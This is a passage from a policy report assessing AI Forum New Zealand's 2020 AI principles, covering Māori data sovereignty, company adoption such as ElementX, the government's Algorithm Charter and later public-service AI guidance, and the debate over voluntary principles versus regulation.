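Finally, the principles lack any procedure for finding out about a system, objecting to it or stopping it. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that the iwi framework includes regular monitoring for bias and the ability to leave or change a system if prejudice emerges. Te Kāhui Raraunga also recommended an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. The right to exit is particularly useful because it has to be in the contract before anyone knows whether the system is biased. The Forum's nearest equivalent,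 settling accountability and liability before deployment, does not require a right to exit.

In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission recommended a national approach to assessing AI risks, developed with Māori and covering companies as well as government agencies. It also recommended a national digital infrastructure strategy that upholds Māori data sovereignty. The Commission cannot require the government to act on either recommendation.

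When the supermarket group Foodstuffs South Island trialled live facial recognition, it chose to apply Te Kāhui Raraunga's data governance model, which was written for the public sector. According to the Commission, the model influenced who went on the watchlist and how the company responded when the system misidentified someone.

### The Forum's Māori advisory panel

The Forum now has a Māori advisory panel, Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko. AI Forum NZ's *Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko*, an undated web page, gives no founding date, but the panel existed by July 2025, when its chair, Taiuru, mentioned it in the lecture. Its role is to advise the Forum on its commitment to Te Ao Māori and to explore how AI affects Māori. The nine members include academics, technology entrepreneurs and managers from ANZ and Spark. One member, Dr Val O'Reilly of the tribe Kāi Tahu, has the same name as someone thanked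 for editorial suggestions in the 2020 acknowledgements, but nothing else links the two.

An advisory panel shares in decisions only if the Forum lets it. Taiuru also counts two governance seats "on the Council", presumably the Forum's Executive Council, which carry more power over decisions than the panel does.

The lecture *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (Taiuru, 2025) was about government as much as the Forum. Taiuru, speaking personally and not for the Forum, criticised that year's national AI strategy for mentioning neither Te Tiriti nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty, although the strategy did refer to the OECD's principles. If the criticism is right, the Forum's one-page text from 2020 went further on this point than the government did five years later.

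Taiuru had also used official information requests to ask 39 government bodies about Māori data. Sixteen had no definition of it, and 28 had allocated no staff time to it. Agencies with a duty under Te Tiriti are often not equipped to carry it out, so private firms that have only been asked to respect Te Tiriti are unlikely to do much.

### Scoring the principles with Critical Tiriti Analysis

Knobel (2026), in *Does the Responsible AI Guidance Adequately Protect Māori*, published in a Victoria University of Wellington journal, assessed official guidance with Critical Tiriti Analysis, a method for judging how far a policy honours Te Tiriti. The paper is about the Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service, which the government wrote for its own agencies, and not about the Forum's principles. (Knobel dates the guidance to 2022, while the Human Rights Commission cites part of it as from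 2025.)

Knobel's main concern is workplace safety, where the serious injury rate is 31% higher for Māori workers than for others. Bad data could mislead a model that directs inspectors. The model may overestimate the risk at Māori businesses if inspectors used to target them, or underestimate it and leave Māori workers unprotected if those workers under-report problems.

The scale runs from Silent (no reference) through Poor (tokenistic), Fair and Good to Excellent (Māori leadership is central). The guidance scored Poor on three criteria and Silent on two. The table's ratings of the Forum's text use the same scale but are this report's own interpretation.

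| Criterion | Official guidance (Knobel) | Forum's text (own reading) | Reason for the Forum's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori world views shape the text | Poor | Poor | One heavily qualified mention of Te Ao Māori |
| Māori share in governing | Poor | Silent | No role for Māori in decisions |
| Māori control their data | Silent | Silent | No mention of Māori data |
| Equity and redress | Poor | Poor | Bars unjust discrimination, but offers no remedy |
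| Accountability to Māori | Silent | Silent | No monitoring or reporting |

The Forum's text scores slightly lower than the official guidance. A generous reader could raise its data score to Poor, because tino rangatiratanga over taonga arguably includes data, but a company would need to know that already to read the text this way.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Forum. The method is meant for policy based on the Treaty, and a private association cannot hand over a share of the Crown's power. Almost any one-page text would score badly, since most of the criteria concern institutions and procedures. The most distinctive thing the Forum did was ask private firms to respect rights that bind mainly the Crown, and this earns no points on the scale.

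There is a good case for a short, general text. Many of its readers had no legal duty under Te Tiriti and may have known little about it, and the Forum wanted the principles to be "simple, succinct and user friendly". The Forum also had no evident mandate from iwi to define Māori rights, so it could reasonably point to Te Tiriti and leave Māori to argue what it means. More detail does not guarantee better results. Taiuru argues that the common Māori data models do not work outside academic publications, and that agencies do best when they fit a model to their existing data governance with help from experts in data and in *tikanga* (Māori custom). Participants in the Te Kotahi study wanted guidelines as well as regulation, because guidelines can keep up with the technology.

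The Forum could have kept the principles brief and still pointed to more detailed guidance. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, had published six principles in 2018, on matters such as authority, consent and collective benefit. The working group named five international texts among its sources but no Māori ones. The principles would also have fitted on a page with an added sentence asking firms to involve Māori early when a system uses their data or makes decisions about them.

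## What companies and government have done with the principles

The Forum has no sign-up list for its principles, so evidence of their influence has to come from company statements, reference lists and acknowledgements. The strongest evidence would be an organisation that changed what it did because of the principles. A citation is weaker, because people often cite documents that didn't affect their decisions. A shared author is weaker still, since that person may have had the same ideas anyway. Similar wording is the weakest evidence, because most lists of AI principles resemble each other and the Forum openly borrowed from five of them.

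### ElementX

The clearest case of adoption is ElementX, an Auckland consultancy that builds AI products for other companies. According to *Generative AI*, the AI Forum's article about the company, ElementX uses the principles before a project starts to decide whether the intended use is appropriate. ElementX made its first chatbot, which sold insurance through Facebook Messenger, in 2017, and has since built a digital assistant for Southern Cross customers and a gift recommendation engine for the retailer The Warehouse.

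If the project goes ahead, the team assesses how a failure could affect the client and its customers. It then plans how to test the product with test data, benchmarks and quality checks before any customer uses it. With large language models, the team also restricts what the product can output and has people check the final results. Ming Cheuk, ElementX's co-founder, advises clients to set rules for how their staff use AI, to find out where their data goes and to disclose any use of generative AI.

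The first check is well timed, because turning down a project costs a consultancy least before work begins. But the article has no example of a project that ElementX refused or redesigned because of the principles. The testing is good practice that a careful software firm might follow anyway. ElementX credits its more formal processes partly to another Forum product, the governance toolkit.

Cheuk summarised the principles as "human-centred values, fairness, privacy, those types of things". The phrase "human-centred values" is not in the Forum's text, but it was in the heading of the second OECD principle in the original 2019 version. Cheuk's three items also match, in order, the second, third and fourth of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. An interview answer need not quote the principles exactly, but this one would fit a firm that follows AI ethics in general as well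 as one that works from the Forum's principles.

The account is not independent either, because the Forum published it and Cheuk was an executive member of the Forum when the University of Auckland profiled the company in 2023. It may also be out of date. The Forum's *AI Governance* news page dates the article to 13 October 2025, but the text treats ChatGPT as new, so it was probably written about two years earlier.

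Other companies may use the principles without saying so, since the Forum doesn't certify or list companies that use them. The Forum's governance website still names the principles, along with the government's Algorithm Charter, as a framework to align with, but it also advises beginners to write their own statement of AI principles. A firm could take most of its statement from the Forum's page without outsiders being able to tell.

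### Government citations and the Algorithm Charter

The government's data website, data.govt.nz, hosts a copy of the principles and lists them among other work that "shapes the government algorithm transparency and accountability environment". This is limited evidence of influence, because the list is broad and includes Digital Nations, a network of governments, and a general Forum report on AI. The website also gives no example of anything the principles changed.

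That web page is mainly about the Algorithm Charter, which the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, launched in July 2020. Government agencies that sign the Charter make six commitments:

- to explain how algorithms inform their decisions
- to embed a Te Ao Māori perspective, consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi
- to consult the people whom algorithms affect
- to understand the limits of their data and manage bias
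- to have algorithms peer reviewed, to protect privacy, ethics and human rights
- to keep human oversight, with a contact for public inquiries and a way to appeal decisions

By December 2021 the Charter had 27 signatories, including more than half of government departments. By July 2023 it had 29.

The Charter came out four months after the Forum's principles, but the government had already published a draft in October 2019. The data website traces the Charter to a 2018 review of algorithms in government and to principles for using data that the Privacy Commissioner and the Government Chief Data Steward published the same year. If either text influenced the other, the draft Charter more likely influenced the Forum's principles. The draft already mentioned Te Ao Māori, and the Forum sent in comments on it, according to the AI Forum's *Algorithm Charter* notice.

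The Forum was one of 34 submitters on the draft Charter, according to data.govt.nz's *Consultation and submissions summary*, and called the draft "an important step". Together with Microsoft, it argued that the scope should be broader than algorithms and suggested calling it an "Artificial Intelligence Charter". The government kept the original title. Other submitters asked why the draft did not refer directly to the Treaty. The final version does, and that reference more likely came from their submissions than from the Forum's principles.

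Two later government documents cite the principles. The first is data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), written by the consultancy Taylor Fry. It lists the principles among nine background documents on data and AI in New Zealand, but it compares the Charter with frameworks from the Australian, British and Canadian governments.

The second is the 2023 guide to algorithm impact assessment, in which Stats NZ lists the principles among more than 30 references. Stats NZ also names the Forum as one of six places where agencies can find support, and the Forum is the only private organisation of the six. The guide is the strongest link between the principles and government, because its author, Frith Tweedie, had also co-led the group behind the principles. But Tweedie could have brought the same expertise to the guide even if the Forum had never published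 anything.

### Guidance since 2024

DLA Piper's *New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework* (2025) reports that Cabinet adopted the OECD's AI principles in June 2024 to guide the development of AI in New Zealand. From then on, anyone wanting a short, officially backed list of AI principles had a better choice than the Forum's.

The Government Chief Digital Officer, Paul James, launched the Public Service AI Framework on 30 January 2025 (Department of Internal Affairs, 2025). Agencies do not have to follow it. Its five principles follow the order of the OECD's principles and keep most of the wording of their headings. In places, they are more specific than the Forum's. For example, the *Public Service AI Framework* asks agencies to tell the public when they use AI, how they developed it and how it affects outcomes.

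Ideas that the Forum had and the OECD did not are a fair test of the Forum's influence. The Framework's principles include none of the three that stand out: respect for rights under Te Tiriti, respect for elections and informed public debate, and the rule that accountability and liability must be settled before deployment. The Framework does mention the Treaty of Waitangi elsewhere, in a list of laws and policies that agencies need to consider.

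The Framework had other sources besides the OECD. Taiuru (2025), in *My View*, noted that the Algorithm Charter was one of them but could not see that the Framework incorporated it at all. Taiuru did not mention the Forum's principles, so the Framework may be linked to them, but this is unconfirmed.

IT Professionals NZ's *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI* quotes Tweedie as calling the Framework "sorely lacking in much-needed detail". Tweedie also objected that "safe" has no settled meaning in AI and that the Framework left out AI literacy. The objection to "safe" is reasonable, but the Forum's own principles depend just as heavily on the word "appropriate". Both texts needed more detailed guidance to follow them. The government published some for generative AI at the same time as the Framework, while the Forum took more than three years to launch its governance website.

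In July 2025 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) released a national AI strategy and guidance on responsible AI for businesses. *Going for Growth*, the Cabinet paper in which the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology proposed launching the strategy, states that the aim is to enable the uptake of AI across the economy. MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discloses that the ministry used AI for some of the ideas in it. To show that it had done so responsibly, MBIE cited the Government Chief Digital Officer's guidance and its signature on the Algorithm Charter.

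The Forum was more directly involved in the business guidance. MBIE's *Continuing the conversation* says the ministry consulted members of the Forum's Executive Council and its governance working group. The AI Forum's *Welcome to the First Edition of the AI Governance Working Group* (2025) reports that some of the group's members contributed to the guidance. This is good evidence of the Forum's influence as an organisation, but neither account mentions the 2020 principles.

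Johniel Bocacao, a government data specialist, and two academics wrote a white paper on official AI guidance. One of its chapters, *The GCDO’s PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, compares the advice for businesses with the advice for the public service. It rates the business version as more supportive of Māori authority over data, although only the Crown has formal commitments to Māori. The Forum had made a similar choice in 2020, when it asked private firms to respect rights that bind mainly the Crown. Its members could have brought the idea to the business guidance, but MBIE also heard from several other organisations and did not specify who suggested what.

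The people involved often overlap. Alistair Knott, who commented on both the principles and the Stats NZ toolkit, also co-authored the white paper. Tweedie now sits on an expert panel that advises the Government Chief Digital Officer. Bocacao and colleagues also thank an Emma Naji at Stats NZ, presumably the person who ran the Forum when it published the principles. New Zealand has so few specialists that the same names would probably recur even if the principles had had no effect.

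### The dispute over voluntary principles

Cabinet prefers "light-touch" regulation of AI, in proportion to the risk. According to the Government Chief Digital Officer, Cabinet considers that existing law already provides some guardrails. It would consider further regulation only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and would rather use existing mechanisms than pass a separate AI Act. DLA Piper contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act imposes duties that depend on an organisation's role and a system's risk, with large penalties for breaching them.

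The approach has support outside government. Taiuru, often a critic of official policy on Māori data, thinks that a separate AI Act would discriminate against Māori and probably hinder AI development. But Taiuru expects that New Zealand will eventually have to regulate, partly to protect itself from foreign technology companies.

The Algorithm Charter is the best local test of voluntary commitments, because agencies signed it publicly and reviewers have checked what they did next. The first results were fairly good. Taylor Fry found almost universal support for the Charter in 2021, and most signatories had made changes at least partly because of it. Some had published lists of their algorithms or set up ethics committees. Some asked suppliers harder questions or chose a simpler model over a more accurate one so that people could oversee it properly. No agency said the Charter had stifled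 innovation.

However, most agencies had so far done only the easier work, such as listing their algorithms and rating the risks. One agency known for its sophisticated use of algorithms had not signed, mainly because it feared it lacked the resources to comply. The reviewers thought it might have overestimated the effort. Still, this is a basic problem with voluntary rules, since organisations have more reason to stay out if complying would require them to change a lot.

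Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, had predicted in its 2019 submission that a charter was "highly likely to fail". It wanted regulation with mechanisms for accountability and redress. The review supported parts of this criticism. Some agencies worried that the Charter's risk ratings were easy to manipulate, because each agency rates its own algorithms. Experts pointed out that people had very little opportunity to challenge decisions informed by an algorithm. The reviewers concluded that "some greater enforcement might be necessary" to keep public acceptance. The Charter's voluntary nature was outside their terms of reference, so they suggested milder measures such as a public register and non-binding audits.

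The government has been slow to act on even the review's suggestions. In *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, another chapter of the white paper, Bocacao sorts them into seven groups. The government had completed two, a better risk assessment tool and a forum where agencies share examples. Two more had advanced mainly through work by others. Bocacao found no public evidence of progress on the remaining three, which include an oversight body and a register, although the Government Chief Digital Officer has promised a central AI register by 2027.

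In December 2025, a search of every signatory's website found only one agency-wide list of algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice. The search may have missed some, since Taylor Fry had found that the police also published one. If a researcher looking for these lists cannot find them, members of the public are unlikely to find them either.

Canada took a different route by binding its own agencies without regulating the whole economy. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to publish their impact assessments, and specifies what an adequate explanation contains and which systems need peer review. The Canadian government has reviewed the directive four times, while New Zealand has reviewed the Charter once. Canada's rules are weaker in one respect, because they do not require agencies to consider indigenous perspectives.

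In the white paper, Bocacao and colleagues criticise the Charter's lack of specificity and enforcement, but they think existing legislation is adequate for the government's own use of AI. The Official Information Act 1982, for instance, already sets a minimum standard of transparency for important automated decisions. They want the government to merge its overlapping guidance and connect it to these laws. They also agree with the experts who have called for explicit regulation to address AI's broader harms.

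This distinction matters for the Forum's principles because many of the people they address work in companies. Someone turned down by an agency's algorithm can request information under the Act and may be able to challenge the decision through judicial review. A bank customer can use privacy and discrimination law but has no general right to the bank's reasons for a decision. The case for relying on existing law is therefore weaker for companies than for agencies.

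A company has one incentive that a government agency lacks, because its customers can leave. But customers can respond only to uses of AI they know about, and the Forum's principles do not require a company to publish anything. The Charter has public signatories, an official review and assessment tools, yet its results have been patchy. Principles with none of these probably change less, except in firms that already wanted to follow them. The Forum's working group acknowledged in 2020 that self-regulation does not replace law.
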